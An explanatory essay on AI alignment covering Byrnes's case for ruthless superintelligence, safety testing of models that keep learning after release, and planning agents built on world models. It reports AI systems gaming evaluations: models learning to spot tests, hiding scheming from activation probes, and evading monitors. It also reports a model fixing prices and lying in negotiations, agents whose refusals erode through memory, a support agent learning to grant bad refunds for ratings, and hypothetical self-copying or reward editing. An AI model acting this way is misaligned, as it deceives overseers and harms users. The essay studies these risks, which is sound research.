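Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn roughly as a brain does, draws a grim conclusion from this in his February 2026 post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means a system far more capable than people. Random actions would never lead an AI to found companies or invent new sciences by itself, and he thinks only two explanations for such an ability work in practice.

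One way an AI can gain abilities is by imitation, learning to predict what a skilled person would do and then doing the same thing. Byrnes thinks that language models get nearly all their abilities this way, in pretraining, and that they aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate aren't.

The other explanation, which he calls consequentialism, is that the system has preferences about the future and searches for actions that satisfy them. Reinforcement learning and planning both work like this, and by default neither rules out any means of raising the score. A goal of making a user happy becomes a goal of maximising the probability that the user is happy, which makes drugging the user a good plan. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

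So the kindness of today's models comes from human text, and Byrnes doesn't expect it to last. He thinks that language models will never get far beyond what people have written if they remain imitators, and that a different kind of AI will overtake them. He also thinks any method that does push them further will have to involve so much learning from results that the human influence fades.

He explains the second possibility by imagining millions of language models in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no human input. People invented agriculture, mathematics and industry from nothing. To do the same, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up, so they would have to check ideas against some objective. Learning from that objective would eventually outweigh everything from pretraining. In terms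 of Bayes' rule, the characters learned in pretraining are the starting odds, and enough new evidence overwhelms them. Byrnes also expects that the result would not be a human character at all.

He admits that people are an exception. They usually pursue long-term goals without being ruthless, which he attributes to evolved social instincts. He thinks there is probably a way to build something similar into AI, but that nobody knows how yet.

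### Replies to Byrnes

Several readers questioned whether there are only two explanations. One pointed out that people constantly learn from things that surprise them, which is neither copying others nor pursuing a goal. When another reader asked why nothing else could work, Byrnes answered that if another promising approach existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is the weakest part of his case, because it depends on how well the field has searched for alternatives.

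Another reply is that models will need to keep learning, but that this need not wear away their character. People interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. A model with a decent character might do the same, particularly if its developers kept training that character. The commenter who made this argument put the chance of ending up with "nice AIs" above 50%, but was less confident about superintelligence. Researchers can begin to test now whether a released model's character drifts as it continues to learn.

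A third group thinks selection could produce real kindness, as it did in human evolution, where someone who only pretended to care about friends would eventually give themselves away. People overseeing an AI would have better tools than friends do, since they can record everything it does, rerun a situation with changes and examine its activations. Byrnes replies that a capable system would work out when it was being watched. If developers trained against signs of scheming in the activations, they would also be teaching the system to hide them. Both arguments depend on how well people can inspect these systems, and work on transformers can't settle that for a different design.

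*The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives reasons to be glad that AI developed through language models. These models learned to talk, and absorbed human knowledge and values, long before they were capable of taking over. Developers can therefore ask a model during training whether it is picking up bad drives. They can also show it examples of good behaviour and rely on it to generalise, where older methods required a formal definition of good behaviour. The need for huge amounts of computing power also limits how many organisations can compete, and how fast.

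Commenters objected that neural networks are unusually hard to inspect compared with hand-written programs, and that companies are moving fast enough to get even an easy problem wrong. The post is more compatible with Byrnes's view than its title suggests, because most of the advantages it describes come from human text, which he expects developers to outgrow. The disagreement is over how far language models can go while still relying on that text.

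Current behaviour doesn't settle whether Byrnes or the persona account is right. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It agreed with competitors to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Byrnes could call this the start of ruthless optimisation. A defender of the persona account could say that the model was playing a cut-throat businessman, a character common in its training text.

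Byrnes named some results that would surprise him. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning from random weights, and got a system that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if heavy reinforcement learning turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish in every language and the model still behaved decently. Companies are already building models that could produce the second result, but the first would require someone to give up their cheapest source of ability, so researchers may have to wait a long time for it.

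## Safety testing when a model keeps learning after release

Developers test a model before releasing it and publish the results, which researchers expect to describe the model people will use. Researchers also expect safety training to override what the model learned earlier, because it comes near the end of training and the weights don't change afterwards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 sequence of posts on LessWrong, calls this the "last-mover advantage" of safety work.

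Both expectations depend on the weights staying fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. An evaluator who tests a frozen model tests the same model that users will get, and the result holds until the next version. If the model learns during use, the evaluator has tested it only as it was at release.

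### Ways of learning after release

A released system can learn through text notes, stored activations or updates to its weights. The first two leave the weights unchanged. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats continual learning as managing context.

It is rarer for a released model to keep learning through changes to its weights. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend reported that the coding company Cursor updated its Tab model several times a day.

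Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes "sleep", a method for general-purpose language models that Google Research published on 27 October 2026. While the model is in use, it holds new information in short-term memory. In a scheduled offline phase, it switches on unused groups of weights, trains them to reproduce what the memory held, and clears the memory. It then generates practice examples that mix knowledge from different fields and trains on the best of them. In one test, the model learned new languages one after another and forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones. The other tests covered recall, factual knowledge and maths, so none of the tests would show whether the model still refused harmful requests.

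The other result comes from a 16 November preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and co-authors, covered in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). They gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to its own weights, graded answers to practice problems and a programming workspace. The model could try out an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions made no edit or broke themselves, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. Fan and co-authors want a person to approve every model made this way.

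### Bounded and readable updates

According to the forum post, continual learning is much riskier when the updates are unbounded and unreadable. Updates are bounded if they can't take a model arbitrarily far from the version that testers examined, and readable if a person can see what the system has learned. Both are matters of degree, so the table gives the typical case for each kind of learning.

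| Kind of learning | Can people read it? | How far can it move the model? | How can developers undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes | yes | as far as text in the context window can | edit or delete the note |
| Stored activations | partly, if each one corresponds to a known text | as far as the stored vectors can steer fixed weights | delete the stored vectors |
| Weight updates between tested versions | rarely | as far as the training between two tests can | return to the previous version |
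| Weight updates during use | rarely | no limit, unless developers set one | return to a saved copy and lose everything learned since |

Developers can delete a bad note without changing the others, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a single harmful lesson from a model's weights.

It also suggests drift bounds, which would trigger a new evaluation if a released model moved too far from its tested state. Choosing how to measure that distance is difficult. The Rio Times describes an experiment by Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Since a single direction controls much of refusal, an equally small edit could probably remove a good deal of it. A bound on behaviour would be more useful than a bound on weights,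 but it would require testing the model's behaviour after every update, which the bound was meant to avoid.

### How long a clean test result lasts

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a team runs 3,000 test scenarios before release and finds no failures. If the model fails in a fraction p of such scenarios, and the scenarios are independent, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

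This falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.001. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but only for the version they tested and in situations like the ones they tested.

Now suppose the model updates itself every week, and each update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault. The chance of at least one fault within a year is

1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 0.41.

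So even if a result was sound on the day of release, there is a 41% chance that a fault has appeared by the end of the year. Testing again every quarter would cut the chance of a new fault between tests to about 12%, provided that each round found every fault present. But if a fault appeared in only one conversation in 10,000, another 3,000 scenarios would miss it about three times in four.

The number of faults also depends on how many models are updating. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a February 2026 talk at Harvard and Stanford, the machine-learning researcher Stephanie Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company with its own model that updates every minute. On the weekly schedule above, about 200 of the 500 models would pick up a fault within a year. With updates every minute, the chance of a fault per update would have to be about one in a million to keep each model's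 yearly risk at 41%.

### Audits, data filters and the choice of training data

Automated tools can test a frozen model in thousands of scenarios. An agent that has worked somewhere for months is harder to audit, because its behaviour may depend on what it remembers. Testers could invent a large bank of memories for it, but the forum post cites Alex Mallen's argument that they would struggle to imitate the chains of cause and effect that build up in real use. For example, over several months, a promise to a colleague might lead to a complaint, from which the agent draws a lesson. Testers could also examine the working agent at regular intervals, which would be expensive, or test it without its memories and hope that the results still apply when it has them.

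Chan warns that a model may adapt to tests it is given repeatedly, especially if its results feed back into its learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that a model could learn to recognise systematic questioning and behave more cautiously in response. Testers can avoid part of this by testing a copy and then deleting it, so the working model never learns from the test. But if developers keep the updates that pass and discard the ones that fail, they are still selecting for models that do well on that test.

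Developers also protect models by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. According to the forum post, O'Brien and co-authors showed in 2025 that this is currently the strongest defence against fine-tuning a model to make it harmful. A frozen model can use the missing material only if someone puts it in the context window, and only for that conversation. A model that learns in use could build up the same knowledge over months. A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect a customer's whole dataset at once, but a malicious user could feed a learning agent dangerous material in innocent-looking pieces over time. An agent might also learn how to get round monitoring systems from information it comes across at work.

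Developers also lose control over what the model generalises from, because after release users choose the tasks and word the requests. During post-training, developers can drop tasks that might cause emergent misalignment, or use inoculation prompting to reword requests.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. The assistant learns that people who object are usually legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it.

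### Measured decay in agents that learn

The scenario is invented, but researchers have measured something similar. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out harmless tasks on websites and in simulated households. After each task, the system condensed what had worked into a short text memory, and at each later step it retrieved the three most relevant memories. The model's weights never changed. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks and counted how often the agents carried them out.

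All seven models carried out a larger share of the harmful tasks on all three tests. Zhao and colleagues checked whether longer prompts were the cause by removing the memories and padding the instructions to the same length. The table shows the results on one of the web tests, with memories that the agents collected as they worked.

| Model | Before | With memories of harmless tasks | Longer prompt without memories |
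|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Zhao and colleagues think the rise happens because the memories are all about how to get things done, which makes an agent more inclined to complete the next task. Retrieving more memories made the effect stronger. Adding memories of refusing harmful tasks removed most of the rise, but the agents then did worse on harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too much.

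Some of the rise reflects improved competence rather than lost caution. In the household tests, between 18% and 39% of the cases that turned from safe to unsafe did so because the memories helped the agent produce output in the right format. Formatting errors had previously kept those agents from doing harm. On the web test in the table, this accounted for at most 17% of cases. The models are also one or two generations old, and GPT-4o did all the judging.

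Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger drop. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B solve programming problems for three rounds and distil strategies from its work into memory. Its refusal rate on requests for malicious code then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of those requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

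Shao and colleagues also studied models that train on problems they set themselves. The share of safe replies, measured every 10 steps over 200 steps, fell steadily. Some of the models were base models without assistant training, so they had less safety behaviour to lose than a finished product would. They then tried to restore safe behaviour with a short round of safety training after the self-training. This raised one model's share of safe replies only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. They describe this safety training as lightweight, and a longer round might do better.

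Behaviour can change even if the weights and memory stay the same. In another experiment, a program searched for the best arrangement of several calls to the same model and selected one that generates three answers and combines them. On requests for malicious code, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and the harmful ones were often more detailed.

Chan suggests that solving continual learning in the right way would remove many of these problems, since a model that never forgot anything wouldn't forget its safety training. The memory experiments count against relying on this, because the agents in Zhao and colleagues' study did more harm even though their weights hadn't changed and they had forgotten nothing. Forgetting and safety also need separate tests. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports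 that agents could update their weights on the job and keep their skills in other environments, but it measured only task performance.

The constant weekly risk assumed in the worked example is too simple. Zhao and colleagues saw attack success rise sharply at first and then level off, though safety kept declining in runs longer than 800 steps. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) also found that much simpler agents, which learned to control simulated bodies, broke their safety limits more often each time the task changed, although the limits stayed the same. A tester with a limited budget should probably concentrate on the first weeks after release and on the days after an agent gets a new kind of work.

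### How an agent's goals could change

An agent that refuses less often may still have the same goals. The forum post describes three ways those goals might change too, but there is less evidence for this than for changes in refusal.

#### Incentives at work

The post suggests treating learning after release as another phase of post-training, in which the agent is trained to do well at whatever job it has. Some jobs reward bad habits. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulation. Wang and co-authors (2026, not the diffusion study described earlier) trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

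Shao and colleagues observed this kind of learning in a simulated customer-service agent. The agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds earn good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. They tested it with only ten questions every ten rounds, so the timing is approximate, but a weekly average of its risk would have given no warning of a change caused by one conversation.

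In a larger test, they wrote 40 short work histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with past actions and ratings, and gave them to seven leading models of the time. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had earned good ratings before over what the user needed. One medical assistant told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. None of the models did this without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the 60% measures how readily a model follows a bad lesson already in its memory, not how often agents would form such lessons by themselves.

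#### The agent's own reflection

An agent may also change its goals by thinking about them. Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematisation" for when an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Someone who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian has done this. The results can be admirable, such as concern for animals, or appalling, such as a plan to end all suffering by killing everyone.

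According to the forum post, capable agents are likely to reflect in this way because their goals will sometimes conflict. An agent that should be both helpful and honest has to decide which comes first when it can't be both. New situations for which nobody has stated a preference would also prompt reflection, as would changes in how an agent understands the world. For example, after Derek Parfit decided that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, he argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's. Some developers also encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes the model will examine its values and find that it endorses them.

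A frozen model loses its conclusions when the conversation ends, but an agent with memory can save and build on them. The post acknowledges that several other researchers disagree about how likely this kind of reflection is to change an agent's values. An agent might reflect only on how to reach its goals, or its values might be firm enough to stay the same. No experiment has settled the question, and a snapshot test couldn't, because it ends before the agent has had time to reflect.

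#### Spread between copies

Many copies of one model may soon share a memory, as several coding agents on one project already share a file of instructions. A goal that one copy writes down can reach all the others. Mallen argues that goals of gaining long-term influence would spread most readily, because an agent with such a goal has a reason to pass it on.

Something like this already happens through people. Adele Lopez has described personas that persuade users to post text online that will bring out the same persona in other conversations. *Agents of Chaos* reports a two-week live study in which twenty researchers interacted with agents that could run commands on computers. The eleven cases it documents include unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another. Neither source shows a goal spreading through a shared memory, which remains a prediction.

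Readable memory is safer in most respects, but if everything an agent has learned is in a few text files, the agent could copy itself by copying those files, without stealing any weights.

### Testing histories

If an agent's behaviour depends on its past experience, testers have to vary that experience. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends changing the order of events, the gaps between sessions, the subject and the memory settings, and checking whether the system corrects a bad pattern or entrenches it. It adds that simulated users can reveal such patterns but can't show that real people would come to harm. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* proposes running a system through many histories in a sandbox before release, to find out which behaviours it could develop, and forecasting its behaviour after release. The refund case shows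 why forecasting will be hard, since one rating changed everything that followed.

Chan lists some less demanding methods that might still work. One is to check that a model treats two situations alike when it should, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Traffic laws may change between 2025 and 2030, but a self-driving car should obey the current laws the same way by day and by night. Another method is to apply probes to a model's activations while it runs. She notes that nobody had yet applied these methods to models that keep learning, and that they aren't sufficient even for frozen models.

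The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more hopeful about examining a model's internals. If researchers knew which 50 features of a network produced refusal, they could check them after every batch of updates, perhaps before any change in behaviour appeared. But interpretability methods mostly describe networks with fixed weights, and Bosco and Srinivasan found that settings for reading and steering refusal in one model could fail even in a related one. Researchers would first have to learn whether the features stay in the same place as the weights change.

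Developers could also test each update before accepting it. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), which is about robots and similar agents, shows that the safety record alone can mislead, because a test that rejects every update will have a perfect record while the agent learns nothing. Researchers therefore need to count the useful updates that a test rejects as well as the harmful ones it accepts.

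### What continual learning could make easier

Continual learning would also give researchers something new to inspect if agents keep their memory as text. A monitor could then read what an agent believes and has concluded over months, as well as its reasoning in the moment. One reader of the forum post suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may be harder to fake than what it says. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026), an early work on such monitoring, measures how an edit to an agent's skill file changes its tendency to seek out data. So far it has covered one trait and 63 skills from one repository, and an attacker could use the same method to write edits that escape detection. Memory that nobody can read could instead hide long chains of reasoning.

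Developers could also correct faults sooner. When an agent misjudges a new situation, they could train it on that case within days, which might work better than the current practice of adding a line to its standing instructions. The forum post mentions a proposal by Jackson and co-authors (2026) to give a model a little character training every day before it returns to work, which would restore the last-mover advantage each time. Shao and colleagues got a weak result from a single short repair, which suggests that a little training may not be enough.

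Today a reasoning model often can't see its earlier reasoning when someone asks why it did something. An agent with a detailed record of its past might explain its actions better, but only if it were honest about what the record contained.

### Whether developers will keep updates bounded

All of this depends on which kind of continual learning becomes normal. According to the forum post, companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents with unbounded, unreadable updates to the general public, because the risks are obvious and text memory may be enough for most office work. If so, much of what researchers know about testing would still apply. They are already familiar with fixed models that have readable notes, and testers would mainly have to add the notes to what they test. But the drop in refusals from 99.4% to 54.4% occurred in such a system, so bounded and readable updates can still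 undo a good deal of safety training.

Commercial pressure could push the other way. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five frontier agents on nine families of machine-learning research tasks and found that stored state helped them reach good solutions sooner on average. Only Sonnet 4.6 kept a substantial advantage once researchers controlled for timing and the number of attempts. If memory outside the weights gives only modest gains, methods that change the weights could look more attractive. Byrnes argues that inventing new fields would require such changes, because centuries of new knowledge could never fit in a context window. According to the forum post, someone will probably release an open model with unbounded updates eventually, and companies might feel obliged to follow if it were much more capable.

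The post also considers it plausible that companies would keep their continually learning models for internal research and a few trusted partners, and regularly release frozen copies that had passed their tests. The old expectation that the model in use is the one testers examined would then still hold for the public. It would not hold inside the company, and outside researchers would have little chance to notice because they would only see the frozen copies.

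## Agents that plan with a world model

An agent that plans with a world model predicts the results of different sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best predicted result. It may use no words, so researchers might not be able to question it as they can a continually learning assistant. Control engineers have built simple versions for decades, but researchers who have worked only with language models have little experience with such agents.

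### The parts of the agent

Yann LeCun proposed the best-known design in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), while he was still at Meta. He says that almost all of the ideas it combines came from earlier work.

Four modules do most of the work. Perception turns camera images and other readings into a state, a set of numbers that describes the situation. The world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The cost module gives each state a number, which is higher for worse states. The planner, which LeCun calls the actor, looks for actions that keep the total cost low. A decision goes like this:

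1. Perception estimates the current state, s₀.
2. The planner proposes a sequence of actions, a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, one at a time: sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).
4. The cost module adds up the cost of those states: F = Σₜ C(sₜ).
5. The planner changes the sequence to lower F, and steps 3 and 4 run again.
6. When F stops falling, the agent carries out the first action, observes the result and returns to step 1.

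Engineers call this model-predictive control. They usually write the world model and the cost by hand, whereas LeCun's agent learns its world model and part of its cost. The cost of a state is

C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s).

Developers write the intrinsic costs, ICᵢ, and training never changes them. In a robot, they might rise when the battery runs low or a joint is under too much force. The TCⱼ make up the critic, a trained network that estimates the intrinsic cost further ahead so that the agent doesn't have to simulate everything. A module called the configurator sets the weights u and v to suit the task. LeCun calls it the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it could learn to divide a hard task into subgoals.

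Planning is slow, so LeCun also describes training a separate network, called a policy, to copy the planner's choices and go straight from state to action. The agent can then use a practised skill without running its world model or cost function, and a researcher who examined only its plans would miss that behaviour.

### What researchers have built since

Meta's V-JEPA models come closest to the design. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture. During training, the network receives a video with parts hidden and predicts a representation of the missing parts instead of their pixels. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant. For instance, the network can ignore the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

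In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained their system's perception module on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of the arm's movements. The training used no information about which task a video showed or whether the attempt succeeded.

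To set a goal, a person shows the system a picture of the finished scene. The cost of a sequence of movements a is

E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁,

where z is the encoded camera image, s is the position of the arm, P is the predicted encoding after the movements and z_g is the encoded goal picture. The bars mean that the program adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers. The planner draws random candidate movements, keeps the best ones, draws new candidates near those and repeats. The arm then makes one movement, and planning starts again.

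Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations. Each figure below is an average over 20 trials.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
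| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

This result is impressive for so little robot data, but people did some of the planning. For the last two tasks, they supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, the job LeCun gave to the configurator. The system also had no intrinsic costs or critic and judged plans only by the distance to a picture. The experiments therefore don't test the parts of LeCun's design that matter most for safety.

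Other agents use a world model mainly for training. The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and co-authors, learn a simulator and train a policy inside it. A version published in 2025 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. These agents don't search through plans when they act. LeCun and Michael Rabbat, who co-authored V-JEPA 2, have since moved to AMI Labs.

### What happens to intuitions from language models

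The V-JEPA 2 robot takes a goal image instead of a prompt and produces no text, so it can't refuse in words. Given an image of a smashed vase, its planner would look for movements that brought the scene closer to that image. If the vase survived, there would be at least three possible reasons: the cost function might score the result badly, the world model might wrongly predict that the movements would fail, or the planner might never have evaluated them. Only the first resembles a refusal, and the robot's behaviour would look the same in all three cases.

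A researcher can tell them apart, however, by feeding the harmful plan into the world model and checking the predicted result and its cost. A language model has no separate component where a researcher could look up how bad it rates an action. Byrnes considers it useful to know which part holds the predictions and which holds the values, even if researchers can't interpret the numbers in either.

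Agents that plan with a world model have no direct equivalent of a chain of thought. Each state that V-JEPA 2 predicts is a grid of 16 × 16 positions with 1,408 numbers at each, or about 360,000 numbers. A person could watch the predictions of a world model that generates video, but Assran and colleagues found that planning with one was much slower. Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia, took four minutes to plan one movement with 80 candidates in each round. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds with 800, so it was about 150 times faster per candidate. A company that needs a robot to act quickly therefore has a strong reason to use a model like V-JEPA 2, even though nobody can watch its predictions.

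Expectations about character don't apply to agents that plan with a world model. V-JEPA 2 was trained on video of a great many people, but it doesn't act by predicting what a person would do next. The same weights pursue a different aim when given a different goal image, so a harmful aim in one task is no evidence about the aim in the next. LeCun suggests that developers build in social motives by hand, using intrinsic costs that make human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant.

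Fixed weights are a less reliable sign of fixed behaviour in these agents. Changing how many candidate plans the planner tries, or how many steps ahead it looks, can change what the agent does without changing the weights. Test results for a robot that tries 80 candidates may not hold when it tries 800, because a larger search also finds more plans that the world model wrongly predicts will work.

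### How a planner exploits errors

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each of which would really cost 10. Its estimates are imperfect, and each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. The estimates are right on average, but the planner takes the lowest one. The lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen plan appears to cost

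10 − 2.5 × 2 = 5.

It really costs 10. The search has achieved nothing except to find the plan with the most flattering error. Economists know the effect as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Searching harder makes the illusion stronger:

| Plans compared | Apparent cost of the chosen plan | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 10 |
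| 100 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 10 |

Real plans differ in quality, so searching usually helps. If the true costs also varied around 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the best-looking of 100 plans would have a predicted cost of about 2.9 and a true cost of about 6.5. That is well below average, but the reduction is only half as large as predicted.

The problem gets worse when the model is less accurate about some plans than others, because the search favours plans whose predictions are least accurate. Suppose the planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted score. There are 90 familiar plans with a true score of 10, predicted with errors of standard deviation 1, and 10 strange plans with a true score of 12, predicted with errors of standard deviation 4. The planner will choose a strange plan about three times in four, although every strange plan is worse.

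Assran and colleagues guarded against this by limiting each movement to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were rare in the training data. Even within that limit, the learned cost was somewhat inaccurate. In one test, the correct movement was 10 centimetres to one side, but the cost was lowest for a movement of about 5 centimetres. This did little harm because the agent observed the result of every movement and could then cover the remaining distance. Observing the result wouldn't help after an action that the agent can't undo. The camera's position also matters, because the model has to infer directions from the image. The team tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked.

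The worked example exaggerates by treating every error as independent. A network tends to make similar errors about similar plans, so 100 near-identical plans offer fewer chances for an error to make one look better than it is. Assran and colleagues also found that the value of their cost function changed fairly smoothly from one movement to the next, which leaves less room for isolated mistakes. But that result covers a single movement of one arm, and errors accumulate in longer plans because each prediction builds on the one before.

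The chosen plan's score is therefore poor evidence of how good the plan is. A researcher could also score the plan with a second model, trained separately. In the first example, the second model's estimate would average 10, which would expose the problem. But if both models learned from the same data, they may make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the score is right.

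### A language model as one part of the agent

Some expertise with language models still applies if the agent contains one. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, note that a language model could choose the actions during planning, or simulate and evaluate their consequences. How much of that expertise researchers can reuse depends on which of these jobs the language model does.

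If the language model only turns a request into a goal, it can refuse, and people can try to trick it, as with any assistant. But it receives only the request, so it can't catch a harmful plan for a harmless request, such as sweeping the glasses onto the floor to "clear the table quickly". If the language model proposes plans in words, a researcher can read them, though the choice among them still depends on the cost function.

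The most interesting use of a language model in such an agent would be to judge the predicted outcomes. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) predicts that failures of specification will return in reinforcement-learning agents because their developers write the objective in code, not in ordinary language. Using a language model as the judge would let developers state the objective in words again. At every decision, the planner would then search for outcomes that the judge rates too highly, much as an attacker searches for a jailbreak. A researcher who knows how language models misjudge things would probably find the judge's weak points sooner than a control engineer would.

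### Learning the wrong goal

A planning agent can also fail because it has learned the wrong goal. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training.

The standard example dates from 2022, when Langosco and co-authors trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels. The agents earned a reward for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, often passing the coin on the way. The reward was correct, unlike in specification gaming, where a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. But reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward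 in every training level. The failure became less common when the researchers placed the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels.

Those agents had a policy but no planner. Byrnes (2025) explains in *“The Era of Experience” Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* why planning could make the problem worse. An agent that plans far ahead judges most plans with its critic, a learned approximation of the reward. The critic and the reward agree in familiar situations but can differ in new ones, which an inventive planner constantly produces. The reward corrects the critic afterwards, but that is too late if the plan was to copy the agent to another computer or edit the reward itself.

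His clearest example is how people deal with addictive drugs. Many avoid them because they don't want to become addicted. Their brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drugs, but their learned values outweigh that. Some people who are already addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which blocks the drugs' effect, and so change what they will find rewarding. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but to a programmer who had written the reward function, it would mean that the agent had overruled the design.

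LeCun's agent has the same gap, between the fixed intrinsic cost and the trained critic. V-JEPA 2 has no critic, but its goal pictures leave a similar ambiguity. A picture of a cup on a shelf also shows the lighting and everything else on the shelf, and a person who wants the cup moved probably doesn't care about those. An agent with a planner and a critic does have one advantage for testing, because researchers could repeat CoinRun and read the critic's scores for the coin and for the right-hand end before the agent moved.

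### Whether anyone can write the guardrails

LeCun calls the design "objective-driven AI" in slides for a 2023 talk (LeCun, 2023) and maintains that it will be safe and steerable. Developers would include cost terms that act as guardrails. He wants neither learning nor outside changes to be able to alter the intrinsic cost, so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour. He sees safety as an engineering problem, like making cars or aircraft safe, and has argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate.

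The argument has some force, because removing a single direction from a language model's activations can stop it from refusing and undo much of its safety training. A guardrail in the cost function applies to every plan the agent considers, and clever wording can't switch it off.

In a reply to the 2022 paper, Byrnes argued that nobody knows how to write those costs. Several of the drives LeCun mentions would give an agent reasons to resist people. An agent that avoids an empty battery has a reason to make sure nobody can withhold power, and one that seeks novelty has a reason to stop people from limiting what it can explore. Byrnes thinks removing these drives wouldn't be enough, because almost any ambitious goal, such as designing a better solar cell, is easier to reach with more resources and without interference.

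The kinder drives are even harder to get right. LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how a developer would build them, and he says he may have guessed wrong. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each moment for whether someone nearby is happy, praising the robot, or in pain. Developers train a network on the ratings and freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. An agent could then score extremely well by keeping people permanently drugged and grateful, or by finding odd images that the frozen network rates as intense human joy. This is the same problem as with the 100 plans, but the search is far larger and the outcome far worse.

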